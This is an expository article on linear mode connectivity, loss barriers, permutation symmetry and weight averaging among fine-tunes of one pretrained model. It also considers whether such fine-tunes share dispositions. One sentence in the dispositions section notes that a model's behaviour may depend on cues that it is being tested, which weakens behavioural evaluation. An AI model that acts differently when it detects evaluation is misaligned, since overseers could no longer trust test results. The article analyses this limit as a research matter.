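# Linear mode connectivity and merging among fine-tunes of one pretrained model, and what they show about shared values

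## Weight space, loss barriers and dispositions

Two neural networks of the same design have linear mode connectivity if one can blend their weights, the numbers set by training, in any proportion and every blend performs about as well as one would expect from the two originals. Networks that start from unrelated random weights usually lack this property. Copies of one capable model that have each had some further training usually have it, and engineers average, add and subtract the weights of such copies to make new working models, a practice known as model merging. This raises the question of whether models that are close in this sense also tend to act alike, and whether they have anything one could call shared values.

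### Weights, training and loss

The internal numbers are the network's weights. A language model turns a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) through a series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the multipliers. They sit in matrices, layer by layer, but one can write them in a fixed order as a single list, usually denoted θ. A model with eight billion weights is then one point in a space of eight billion dimensions, called its weight space. The distance between two points in this space is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights.

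Training moves the point so as to lower a loss, a number that is small where the model does well. For language models the usual loss on a passage is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, write the loss on a dataset D as an average over its N examples,

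L(θ; D) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ),

and the D deserves attention. No model has a loss as such. It has one loss on English news and another on Python code, and a claim that the loss stays low along some path holds for the data on which somebody measured it. Inputs that differ in kind from the training data, or from the data behind the measured loss, are out-of-distribution.

Developers first pretrain a large language model, which starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token over an enormous amount of text. The result is a base model, the common starting point for later versions. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists Meta's LLaMA-3, with 8 to 405 billion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen3, with 0.6 to 235 billion, among the usual starting points. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on far less data. It can use imitation, in which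 the model learns to reproduce example answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, some procedure scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, used both methods to give models particular traits. For imitation, they trained on 50 answers that displayed the trait. For reinforcement learning, they had a second language model rate each answer for the trait and used the rating as the reward.

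Fine-tuning can change every weight, but some methods restrict how the weights change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns a correction to it, which is the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 correction to it is built from about 131,000. After training, one can add the correction to W, so a LoRA fine-tune is a point in the same weight space as any other fine-tune of the model.

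Two fine-tunes of the same base model are called sibling fine-tunes. A fine-tune's task vector is its weights minus the base model's weights, τ = θ(fine-tune) − θ(base), and shows how much fine-tuning changed each weight and in what direction. The difference between two siblings' weights equals the difference between their task vectors, θA − θB = τA − τB, because the base weights cancel.

### The loss barrier

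To travel in a straight line from model A to model B, one computes

θ(α) = (1−α)θA + αθB

for values of α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.25 every weight is three quarters of A's plus one quarter of B's. Nobody trains these intermediate models. One calculates their weights, runs them on the chosen data and notes the loss. The following five losses are invented.

| α | Loss of the interpolated model | Line joining the endpoint losses | Rise above that line |
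|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (model A) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.15 | 2.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 2.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 2.35 | 2.30 | 0.05 |
| 1 (model B) | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0.00 |

The loss barrier, as Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define it, is the largest entry in the last column:

B(θA, θB) = max over α of { L(θ(α)) − [(1−α)L(θA) + αL(θB)] }.

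Here it is 0.10. An earlier definition, in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), subtracts the mean of the two endpoints from the highest value anywhere on the path. For the values in the table, that is 2.40 − 2.20 = 0.20.

The second figure is misleading because the highest loss on the path is at model B itself, which is simply the worse model. Under the earlier formula, two models whose losses differ by 0.40 always have a barrier of at least 0.20, even if the loss changes linearly between them. Entezari and colleagues changed the formula for this reason. If both endpoints have a loss of 2.00 and the bump stays the same (2.00, 2.05, 2.10, 2.05, 2.00), both formulas give 0.10. The earlier formula is still used, and Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, add the condition that the endpoint losses be about equal. Song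 and Zheng use another version, the highest loss minus the loss of the worse endpoint, which gives zero for the table. By that measure, a blend of a good and a poor model can have no barrier and still be much worse than the good one. Sibling fine-tunes seldom have equal losses on the same data, so from here on "loss barrier" without qualification means the rise above the straight line between the endpoint losses.

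Two models are linearly mode connected on a given dataset if their loss barrier on it is close to zero, with the cutoff set by convention. Frankle and colleagues, who worked with image classifiers, measured the error rate instead of the loss at 30 evenly spaced values of α and treated a barrier under 2 percent as zero.

Researchers often describe connected models as lying in one basin. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) remark in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* that the literature uses this word loosely. It generally means a region of weight space where a given loss or score stays near its best value. One precise definition includes every point whose loss is within some margin of the minimum. Neyshabur and colleagues also require the region to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and the loss to be nearly constant over most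 of the region and higher just outside. Without the convexity requirement, a long winding valley would count as a single basin.

### Straight and curved paths

In 2018 two groups independently found that networks trained from different random starting points can nearly always be joined by a winding path of low loss, even though the straight line between them crosses a high barrier. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, fixed two trained image classifiers as endpoints and joined them by a path with one bend. They then trained the position of the bend by repeatedly picking a random point on the path, measuring the loss there, and shifting the bend to reduce it. The resulting paths had nearly constant loss and error. On the straight line between two VGG-16 networks (a standard image classifier), by contrast, test error rose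 to 90% at the center, which is no better than guessing on a dataset with ten classes.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, borrowed a method from molecular physics. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two endpoints and adjusted each one to reduce its loss, moving it only at right angles to the chain, until loss was low along the whole chain. At most 70% of the images that one endpoint misclassified were also misclassified by the other, so the endpoints were functionally different networks. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, have since built such low-loss paths for a small image generator and a small model that matches images with captions.

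A long enough search can find a curved low-loss path between almost any two good networks, so the existence of one shows very little about how the two are related. Such a path also doesn't help with merging, because the average of two models is the midpoint of the straight line between them, regardless of where the curved path runs.

### Permutation symmetry

Loss rises along the straight line between the weights of independently trained networks partly because the order of hidden units, the intermediate quantities in a layer, is arbitrary. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes.

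A network with two hidden units shows the consequence. Let its output be v₁·r(u₁x) + v₂·r(u₂x), where r replaces negative numbers with zero, and let (u₁, u₂, v₁, v₂) be (3, −1, 2, 5). The output is 6x for positive x and 5 times the size of x for negative x. Swapping the units gives (−1, 3, 5, 2), which produces the same output for every x. The two lists of weights are about 7.1 apart, and their average, (1, 1, 3.5, 3.5), computes a different function, with output 7x for positive x and 0 for negative x.

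Real networks have a great many such rearrangements. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number for ResNet50, a common image classifier, at 10 to the power 55,109. The distance between two independently trained networks therefore reflects both any difference in what they compute and the arbitrary order of their neurons, so distance alone is weak evidence that they compute different things.

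Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most networks found by ordinary training would have no barrier between them if their units were suitably reordered. Ainsworth and colleagues gave the conjecture strong support. Their fastest methods go through the layers one at a time, reorder the units of B to match those of A as closely as possible, and repeat until nothing changes. This removed the barrier between independently trained ResNets on a small image dataset, though only for very wide networks. Kiss and colleagues, using the same alignment, found that a blend of nine tenths of one wide network and one tenth of its aligned partner was on average 0.18 percentage points more accurate than the first network alone. An equal step in a random direction did not improve accuracy. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that sufficiently wide networks merge well even without reordering.

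The transformer, the design behind current language models, has further symmetries. For example, one can rotate the vectors that pass from layer to layer and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate. Theus and colleagues accounted for these symmetries and found low-barrier lines between independently trained models from GPT-2, an early language model family.

Fine-tunes of one base model mostly avoid this difficulty because they start with the same ordering of hidden units, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to disrupt it. In the image networks of Neyshabur and colleagues, two fine-tunes for classifying photographs were 193 units apart, compared with 815 for two networks trained on the same task from scratch. The distance between two such fine-tunes is therefore meaningful, whether or not it predicts anything about their behavior.

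A comparison of outputs avoids the problem altogether. The standard measure is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which for output probabilities P and Q on a given input is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)],

summed over the possible outputs y. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, as the two reordered networks above would if their outputs were turned into probabilities, and it grows as they diverge. If one model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.5, the divergence of the first from the second is 0.37. In the opposite direction it is 0.51, so the order of the two models matters. Like a loss, an average KL divergence belongs to the inputs over which one takes it.

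### Dispositions and goals

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way, such as flattering the user or refusing harmful requests. Some papers use the word propensity instead, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally distinguishes propensity, what a system tends to do, from capability, what it can do. One answer reveals little about a tendency, so researchers score many answers. Hunter and colleagues asked a model at least 100 test questions for each of 24 traits. A language model judge discarded answers that gave no evidence about the trait and rated the rest from 0 to 100.

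A personality questionnaire is not enough to establish a model's dispositions. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item inventory to 56 models. Some items express a trait and others its opposite, so a respondent who has the trait agrees with the former and disagrees with the latter, while one that merely favors high numbers agrees with both. That kind of bias made up 81 to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16% among people. Two fine-tunes of the same pretrained model might therefore get matching profiles simply because both favor the same end of the scale.

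Observed behavior is better evidence of a model's dispositions. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) rewrote questionnaire statements as situations in which a user asks for advice. They drew 20 free-form answers per situation from each of 25 models and counted how often the advice displayed the trait. The models' self-descriptions predicted their advice poorly, and many models described themselves as cautious but then recommended the impulsive option.

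Pooling traits into one score can hide a change in a single trait. In a preliminary run for *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a harmful fine-tune of Qwen3.5-9B changed the overall rate of aligned answers by no more than the noise, but the score for self-interest fell by about 18 points.

Even careful scores measure only what a model does on the tested prompts. Its goals, if it has any, would have to explain its behavior in every situation, including untested ones. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes this gap. If two hypotheses about what drives a model imply the same probabilities for every result a test can produce, no analysis of the results can tell them apart, however much they differ elsewhere. The problem is worse if the model's behavior depends on cues that it is being tested. Tests can still expose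 failures and put limits on behavior within the range they cover. But "shared values" may mean shared dispositions or shared goals, and matching scores are direct evidence only about dispositions.

Shared dispositions matter in practice because they could cause correlated failures. Suppose a hundred companies build products by fine-tuning the same base model. If the products keep one of the base model's tendencies, such as flattering users, a customer who switches suppliers will encounter it again, and a company that uses one model to check another's work will get less protection than it expects. If fine-tuning largely replaces the base model's dispositions, sharing a base model matters much less.

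Agreement among the hundred would not decide between these possibilities, because models with no common base also agree a good deal. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared ten models from different families on dilemmas that divided their human annotators about evenly, and agreement among the models never fell below 83%. We can attribute a resemblance among fine-tunes to their shared base only if they resemble each other more than models with different bases do on the same prompts.

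## Why sibling fine-tunes usually stay connected, and when they do not

Two experiments on image classifiers, published in 2020, showed that networks with a common training history tend to end up in the same linearly connected region, while networks without such a history usually do not. Later work on language models found much the same, with exceptions that depend on how the models were pretrained and fine-tuned.

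### The founding experiments

Frankle and colleagues asked how early in training randomness stops determining which region a network ends up in. Two runs that start from the same weights can still differ, because each sees the examples in a different random order and with different random alterations to the images. The researchers trained a network for k steps, made two copies, finished training each with its own random order and alterations, and looked for the highest error on the straight line between the two sets of final weights. They repeated this for many values of k, each time with three sets of starting weights and three runs per set.

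When the copies were made before any training (k = 0), they shared only their random starting weights. Only LeNet, a network of 266,000 weights that classifies handwritten digits, stayed connected in this case, with error rising by less than a percentage point along the line between copies. In every larger network, the error on the line reached the level of random guessing. Copies of these larger networks were connected if they were made somewhat later in training.

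| Network | Images | Training needed before copies end up connected |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | None |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet, a large photograph collection | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

In experiments with ResNet-20 and VGG-16, Frankle and colleagues found that the barriers between copies depended on the state of the network when it was copied, not on how many training steps remained. They gave every copy a full-length training run, however late it was made, and restarted the schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The barriers were the same as when later copies trained for fewer steps. This version of the experiment is also the closest to fine-tuning, where a developer starts a new run from a trained model.

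The percentages in the table refer to error on test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 needed a larger k to reach the 2 percent cutoff, and Inception-v3 did not reach it for any k tested. The same pair of sibling networks can therefore count as connected on the test images but not on the training images, even though both sets contain the same kind of photographs.

Neyshabur and colleagues extended the comparison to transfer learning, where the second round of training uses a different task from the first. They fine-tuned one pretrained image network twice and trained two other networks on the same task from random weights. They found no barrier between the fine-tunes but clear barriers between the networks trained from scratch, even when both started from the same random weights, which agrees with the k = 0 result above. The fine-tunes also had similar internal features. Pretraining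 had thus brought the weights to a region that contained good solutions to a task not used in pretraining.

A model with a single weight shows how a shared history can keep fine-tunes connected. Suppose the model computes w²·x and the correct answer is x, so a suitable loss is L(w) = (w² − 1)². The weights w = 1 and w = −1 compute the same function with zero loss, but halfway between them, at w = 0, the loss is 1. Gradient descent goes to 1 from w = 0.01 and to −1 from w = −0.01, so a nudge of 0.02 at the start changes which solution the run reaches. At w = 0.5 the same nudge makes no difference, because every run that starts nearby ends at 1.

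Real networks have vastly more weights and solutions, but the early part of their training is sensitive in a similar way. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that even extremely small disturbances in an initial "chaotic" phase reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this effect fades quickly as training continues. They measured divergence by the distance between the weights and the loss barrier, both before and after reordering the hidden units, and by how similarly the two networks' inner layers responded to the same inputs. Fine-tuning normally begins long after this phase, which is probably a large part of why siblings stay connected.

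### Language models and the amount of pretraining

In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) ran similar tests on T5, an early Google language model. They fine-tuned pairs of copies and scored 24 blends of each pair. One of their main tasks was MNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

Copies that saw the same data in different orders were connected. So were copies trained on separate halves of the MNLI data, so connection does not depend on memorizing the same examples. Qin and colleagues also added different random noise to each copy's pretrained weights before fine-tuning, and fully fine-tuned pairs were still generally connected. Siblings can therefore start from different points, as long as those points are close together and in a suitable region.

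When the two copies were fine-tuned on different datasets for the same task, the blends changed gradually. Along the line from a model fine-tuned on MNLI to one fine-tuned on ANLI, a dataset for the same kind of judgment, the MNLI score fell almost steadily and the ANLI score rose. No blend was much worse than both endpoints. When the tasks differed, each model did poorly on the other's task. A model fine-tuned on MNLI scored close to chance on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is favorable, and a model fine-tuned on SST-2 scored close to chance on MNLI. It makes little sense to ask whether these two models are connected on film reviews, because one of them cannot classify the reviews.

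To see what pretraining contributes, Qin and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa, another early language model, from scratch and fine-tuned two copies of each saved checkpoint on MNLI. Longer pretraining improved the connection between the two copies, and beyond 6,250 steps performance did not drop along the line between them. At 2,048 passages per step, that is 12.8 million passages, about a twentieth of the number used to pretrain the original BERT model. At 512 tokens each, they would contain at most 6.6 billion tokens. The public Pythia models, which are small by current standards, were each pretrained on about 300 billion. Too little pretraining can therefore break the connection between siblings, but this is unlikely to happen with a released base model unless the threshold grows steeply with model size.

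Pretraining also moved the good regions for different tasks closer together. When MNLI and SST-2 models were fine-tuned from early checkpoints, some blends on the line between them did badly at both tasks, but this stretch had disappeared by 60,000 pretraining steps.

Long pretraining may not keep all fine-tunes of a model connected. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that fine-tunes of one language model on the same task can fall into a few separate basins, and reordering their hidden units does not appear to connect them.

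### What short distances guarantee

Connection is easier over short distances, and a simple bound gives the relation. Write D = ‖θA − θB‖ for the distance between two models and f(α) for the loss of the blend at α. The curvature of the loss along the line says how its slope changes per unit of distance traveled. It is negative where the loss bends downward, as on the top of a hill. Suppose that the curvature is nowhere below −m. While α goes from 0 to 1, the blend travels a distance D, so the second derivative of f satisfies

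f″(α) ≥ −mD².

Now let g(α) be the rise of f above the straight line joining the endpoint losses. It is zero at both ends, and it has the same second derivative as f, since a straight line has no curvature. Subtract from g the parabola (mD²/2)·α(1−α), whose second derivative is −mD² everywhere. The remainder never bends downward, and it is zero at both ends, so it cannot be positive anywhere between them. Therefore

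g(α) ≤ (mD²/2)·α(1−α).

The product α(1−α) is largest at the midpoint, where it is 1/4. The largest value of g is the loss barrier, which gives

B(θA, θB) ≤ m‖θA − θB‖²/8.

In the one-weight example, the lowest curvature between −1 and 1 is −4, at w = 0. The solutions are 2 apart, so the bound on the barrier is 4 × 2²/8 = 2, while the true barrier is 1. Between w = 0.9 and w = 1.1 the loss curves upward throughout, so m can be set to zero and there is no barrier.

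The bound grows with the square of the distance, so halving the distance cuts the bound to a quarter. In Neyshabur and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuned networks were 193 units apart and the networks trained from scratch were 815 units apart. If m were the same for both, the bound would be about 18 times lower for the fine-tuned networks.

But m need not be the same, and the distance does not reveal it. A loss can bend sharply in a few directions and hardly at all in millions of others, so two pairs at equal distances can have very different barriers. Distance is not even a fixed quantity for a given pair of functions, because one can rescale some weights in a transformer and adjust others to compensate, which changes D and m together. The bound also works in one direction only. It can guarantee that a short line has a low barrier, but a long line may have none either. (It assumes a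 smooth loss too, which networks with hard cutoffs only approximate.)

The most important limit for the question of shared dispositions is that m depends on the data used to measure the loss. The loss along the same line may be almost flat on encyclopedia articles and curve steeply on harmful requests. A small D helps in both cases, but it guarantees a low barrier only where m is also small.

### How short the distances are

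Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, give the distances for a 421-million-weight model that reads a text and picks an answer from a list. They fine-tuned one released checkpoint repeatedly, sometimes changing only the random seed and sometimes adding a different kind of example to the training data.

| Measurement | Distance |
|---|---|
| From zero to the released weights | 1,427.2 |
| From the released weights to one ordinary fine-tune | 6.34 |
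| Between ordinary fine-tunes with different seeds | 6.61 to 6.82 |
| Between any two of the listed fine-tunes | 6.51 to 7.84 |

Fine-tuning moved the weights by 0.44 percent of their norm (their distance from zero). About 16 percent of the weights did not change at all, because the updates were too small to survive rounding in the file format. Fine-tunes with different seeds are less than 7 units apart, whereas they would be 9.0 units apart if their task vectors, each of length 6.34, were at right angles. They are closer because their task vectors point partly in the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.42 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle).

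Two unrelated sets of weights, each with a norm of 1,427 and at right angles to each other, would be about 2,018 units apart. If m were the same for both pairs, the bound on their barrier would be more than 80,000 times the bound for siblings 7 units apart. The siblings' bound is about 6.1 × m, so it guarantees a barrier of at most 0.1 only if m is below about 0.016. Measurements would be needed to tell whether this model's loss curves that gently.

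Khan and colleagues measured accuracy along several of these lines. They report a barrier of 0.7 percentage points (confidence interval 0.1 to 1.5) between two ordinary fine-tunes, each 92.6 percent accurate. This looks more like noise than a real barrier. The lowest score came a tenth of the way along the line, while the midpoint scored 92.7 percent. With 743 test questions, a drop of 0.7 points is about five answers. Taking the lowest of nine intermediate scores also tends to produce a small dip where none exists.

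A larger barrier in the same work results from how the barrier is defined. One fine-tune had learned to judge each answer by its description even when the answer's name was misleading. It scored 82.3 percent on a test of that skill, and the ordinary fine-tune scored 32.7. Khan and colleagues report a barrier of 6.8 points between the two, which is the mean of the two models' scores minus the lowest score among the blends. That lowest score was 50.7 percent, a fifth of the way from the ordinary fine-tune to the other, where a straight line between the two models' scores would give 42.6. All the blends they tested between these two models scored above that line, so there is no barrier when measured against it.

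The line from the released weights to the ordinary fine-tune also has no barrier. Accuracy rose along it from 72.9 to 92.6 percent, and the model at the halfway point reached 89.6 percent.

### Learning rate and noise

A high learning rate takes larger steps and can carry siblings farther apart, so one might expect it to harm merging. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, found that it helps up to a point and then hurts. They combined several training settings into one measure of how much random noise there is in the updates,

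S = η / (B(1 − μ)),

where η is the learning rate, B the number of examples behind each update (the batch size), and μ the momentum, which determines how far earlier updates carry over into later ones. Doubling the learning rate raises S as much as halving the batch size. A learning rate of 0.1 with 128 examples and a momentum of 0.9 gives S ≈ 0.008.

In most of the experiments, pairs of models split off from a common training run. The experiments measured how much more accurate the average of the two models was than a single model. As S rose, this gain first grew and then shrank. For an image classifier with 100 classes, the median gain was 1.2 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.2 and 0.2 points at 0.01, although single models trained at either rate were about 75 percent accurate. Weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, had a similar effect in networks that rescale their internal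 signals. The pattern partly held in a two-layer language model trained on simple children's stories, where higher learning rates and stronger decay made merging more effective.

Two models can have a low barrier between them without gaining from a merge. If they are identical, for example, there is no barrier, but averaging them brings no improvement. Zhang and colleagues found that the inner layers of paired models were more alike when training was less noisy, so merging probably helped little at low noise because the models were too similar. The explanation is different at high noise, since models trained at too high a learning rate failed to merge.

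Fine-tuning showed a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a pretrained image model, on satellite pictures at learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001. The gain from merging grew with the learning rate and was four times as large at the highest rate as at the lowest. But the highest rate gave the worst single models, and the best merged model came from a moderate rate of 0.00003. When they merged fine-tunes for two different tasks, models trained at the highest rate combined badly with those trained at any other rate. The point at which a rate becomes too high will depend on the model and the optimizer, and Zhang and colleagues ran no truly large-scale experiments.

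### Long fine-tuning

In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) varied the length of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights, training each separately for mathematics, code, following instructions, multilingual text and safety. For each fine-tune, they found the optimum, the training step with the lowest loss on held-out examples from its domain. They saved versions trained for between a quarter and five times as many steps as the optimum, and kept the learning rate constant so that the models would keep changing after it.

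The average loss barrier between pairs grew steadily with training time but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the optimal duration. If this is the usual loss per token, a rise of 0.35 lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 30 percent. Kozodoi and colleagues call this moderate, and it is small compared with the barriers between independently trained language models, though not negligible. They measured the barrier against the mean of the endpoint losses, so any difference between those losses counts as part of it.

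Despite the low barrier, a plain average of the five models also lost 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy, over the four domains other than safety, between its best training duration and five times the optimum. Low loss on the line between each pair of models is weak evidence of low loss at the average of all five, unless the whole region between them has low loss.

All these fine-tunes used LoRA with rank-16 corrections. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that the low rank kept the models in the pretrained basin, but they had no fully fine-tuned models for comparison. Earlier work they cite also makes this doubtful, because a higher rank reduced the damage that overlong training does to merging. If their explanation were right, we would expect the extra freedom to increase that damage.

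Qin and colleagues had also found that restricting the trainable weights could weaken connection. They compared full fine-tuning with adapters, which are small added modules trained while the original weights stay frozen. The adapters connected less well, even though they had only 2.38 percent as many trainable weights. Full fine-tunes stayed connected after 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 steps, but longer training sometimes weakened the connection between adapters. When only one of two models trained for longer, the two moved further apart and connected less well.

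Differences in starting weights explain at least part of the performance drop between adapters. The drop was negligible between two adapters that started with the same weights and saw the data in different orders, but large between adapters with different random starting weights. Because adapters are new modules with no pretrained values, their hidden units can end up in different orders, as in two networks trained from scratch, even though the frozen model around them is the same. Qin and colleagues found a curved low-loss path between such adapters, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. LoRA also trains few weights, but in its usual form its correction starts at zero, so every sibling starts exactly at the base model.

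### Independently trained models

Models without a common base need to be aligned before their weights can be blended. In the one-weight example, alignment means replacing w = −1 with w = 1, which removes the barrier without changing the function. Ainsworth and colleagues' method, Git Re-Basin, aligns larger networks by reordering their hidden units, also without changing the function. According to Kiss and colleagues, it worked only on networks that were 16 to 32 times wider than normal and used layer normalization, a way of rescaling a network's signals. Later work removed the need for layer normalization.

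Kiss and colleagues found a small accuracy gain near the ends of an aligned path, which is not itself a failure of connection. The gain was negligible in networks of normal or double width, where a high barrier remained even after alignment. Without alignment, moving a tenth of the way toward the partner network slightly lowered accuracy, even in wide networks. In networks with 95 percent of their weights removed, which cut accuracy from 94.5 to 74.6 percent, the gain grew to about 1.5 percentage points. Good alignment apparently lets a network benefit from a small move toward another, even though accuracy then falls toward the middle of the path.

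Reordering the units is not enough to connect large language models that were pretrained separately. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) tested this on pairs of published models with the same design. In each Pythia pair, for instance, one model learned from a text collection and the other from the same collection with duplicates removed. For the pair with a billion weights, plain blending gave a loss barrier of 4.60. Matching the weights as closely as possible first, with rotations as well as reorderings, gave a barrier of 4.75.

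So Li and Shen use the loss to find the alignment. Starting from the closest match, their program picks a random α and some Wikipedia passages, blends the two models and computes the blend's loss. It then adjusts the rotations and other transformations applied to both models to lower this loss, and repeats the process tens of thousands of times. Each transformation preserves its model's function, so only the blends between the endpoints change.

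| Pair of models | Barrier without alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| OLMo, 7 billion weights | 8.10 | 1.53 |

The Pythia figures show that much of the original barrier came from how the two models' weights were arranged, but they somewhat understate the barrier that remains. In the smaller Pythia pair, both endpoints have a perplexity of about 17.7 on Wikipedia text (perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better). The blend a tenth of the way along has a perplexity of 13.0, and the midpoint has 22.3. Blends near the ends probably beat the original models because the alignment procedure in effect trained the blends on Wikipedia text while the endpoints stayed fixed. The loss rises by 0.54 from the best tested blend to the midpoint, more than twice the reported barrier.

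Sibling fine-tunes are usually connected without any transformation, which reflects their shared history. The Pythia pairs became connected only after a long search for suitable transformations. Such a search, like the search for a curved path, can succeed for models with quite separate histories, so its success is weaker evidence of a special relationship.

The new connection also held much better on the text used for the search than on other tasks. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the original Pythia model with a billion weights answered 83.9 percent correctly, while an unaligned blend scored 35.5 percent and an aligned one 64.4 percent. On easy questions from ARC, another science test, the original model scored 56.7 percent and the aligned blend 37.2 percent.

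## How averaging the weights of several fine-tunes works

The simplest way to exploit the connection between sibling fine-tunes is to train one base model several times for the same task and average the results. For k fine-tunes the average is

θ̄ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ)/k,

and running it costs no more than running a single fine-tune. It is often better than any of the models that went into it. The practice grew out of an older one, in which researchers average successive states of a single training run.

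### Averaging along one run

*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* traces weight averaging to work on optimization by Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, showed that it could improve neural networks. They trained an image classifier normally for about three quarters of the usual time and then held the learning rate constant, so that the weights kept moving instead of settling. They saved the weights after each pass through the data and averaged the saved copies. With the same amount of training, this raised the accuracy of a 164-layer ResNet on photographs in 100 classes from 78.5 to 79.8 percent.

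Another experiment used a constant learning rate from the start. The individual saved networks were only about 65 percent accurate, but their average reached 81.7 percent, slightly above the 80.8 percent of a conventionally trained network of the same design. Averaging can therefore produce a good network from poor ones, as long as their weights scatter around a good point.

### Model soups

Developers commonly fine-tune a model with many different settings, keep the version that does best on held-out data and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) instead kept the other versions so they could average the weights of separate fine-tunes. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet 72 times, choosing the learning rate, training length and several other settings at random, and set aside about 2 percent of the training images to compare the results.

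A uniform soup is the plain average of all 72 models. The recipe for a greedy soup is as follows:

1. Rank the fine-tunes by accuracy on the held-out images and start with the best one.
2. Average in the next model on the list, giving every ingredient equal weight.
3. Keep the new model if the average is at least as accurate on the held-out images as before, and otherwise drop it.
4. Go on to the end of the list.

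This procedure kept five CLIP models. Wortsman and colleagues also tested an ensemble, which runs every model on each image and averages their outputs. The table's last column gives mean accuracy on five test sets with images, such as sketches, that differ from the training photographs.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | Shifted test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single fine-tune | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
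| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The uniform soup was less accurate than the best single model on ImageNet because it included fine-tunes trained with high learning rates, which were less accurate and sometimes had a barrier between them and the others. The greedy recipe leaves such models out, and by construction its result can't be worse than the best single model on the held-out images.

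The same recipe set an ImageNet record in 2022. It selected 14 of 58 fine-tunes of ViT-G, a larger image model, and averaging their weights produced a model that was 90.94 percent accurate. The previous record was 90.88 percent, and the fine-tune that did best on the held-out images reached 90.72 percent. Gains on text were smaller. With 32 fine-tunes of BERT for each of four tasks, the greedy soup gained 0.5 points on one task, 0.7 on another, and nothing on the other two.

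Gains this small are easy to overstate if the same data are used to choose which models to average and to report the score. Wortsman and colleagues used separate data for each. *Trajectory Soup* (2026), which averages weights across several parallel runs of a language model, acknowledges that its selection signal and reported scores are not fully independent.

### Why an average resembles an ensemble

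Ensembles usually beat their members because the members make partly different mistakes. A single model with the averaged weights gives nearly the same outputs as the ensemble when the members' weights are close together. Izmailov and colleagues explain why with a short Taylor expansion.

Let f(θ) be one output of the network, such as the probability of a certain class, and let Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ̄ be the deviation of model i from the average. Near the average,

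f(θᵢ) = f(θ̄) + ∇f(θ̄)·Δᵢ + terms of order ‖Δᵢ‖².

Now take the mean over all k models. The deviations sum to zero, so the middle terms cancel, and

(1/k) Σ f(θᵢ) = f(θ̄) + terms of order ‖Δ‖²,

where ‖Δ‖ is the largest deviation. The left side is the ensemble's output and f(θ̄) is the output of the averaged model.

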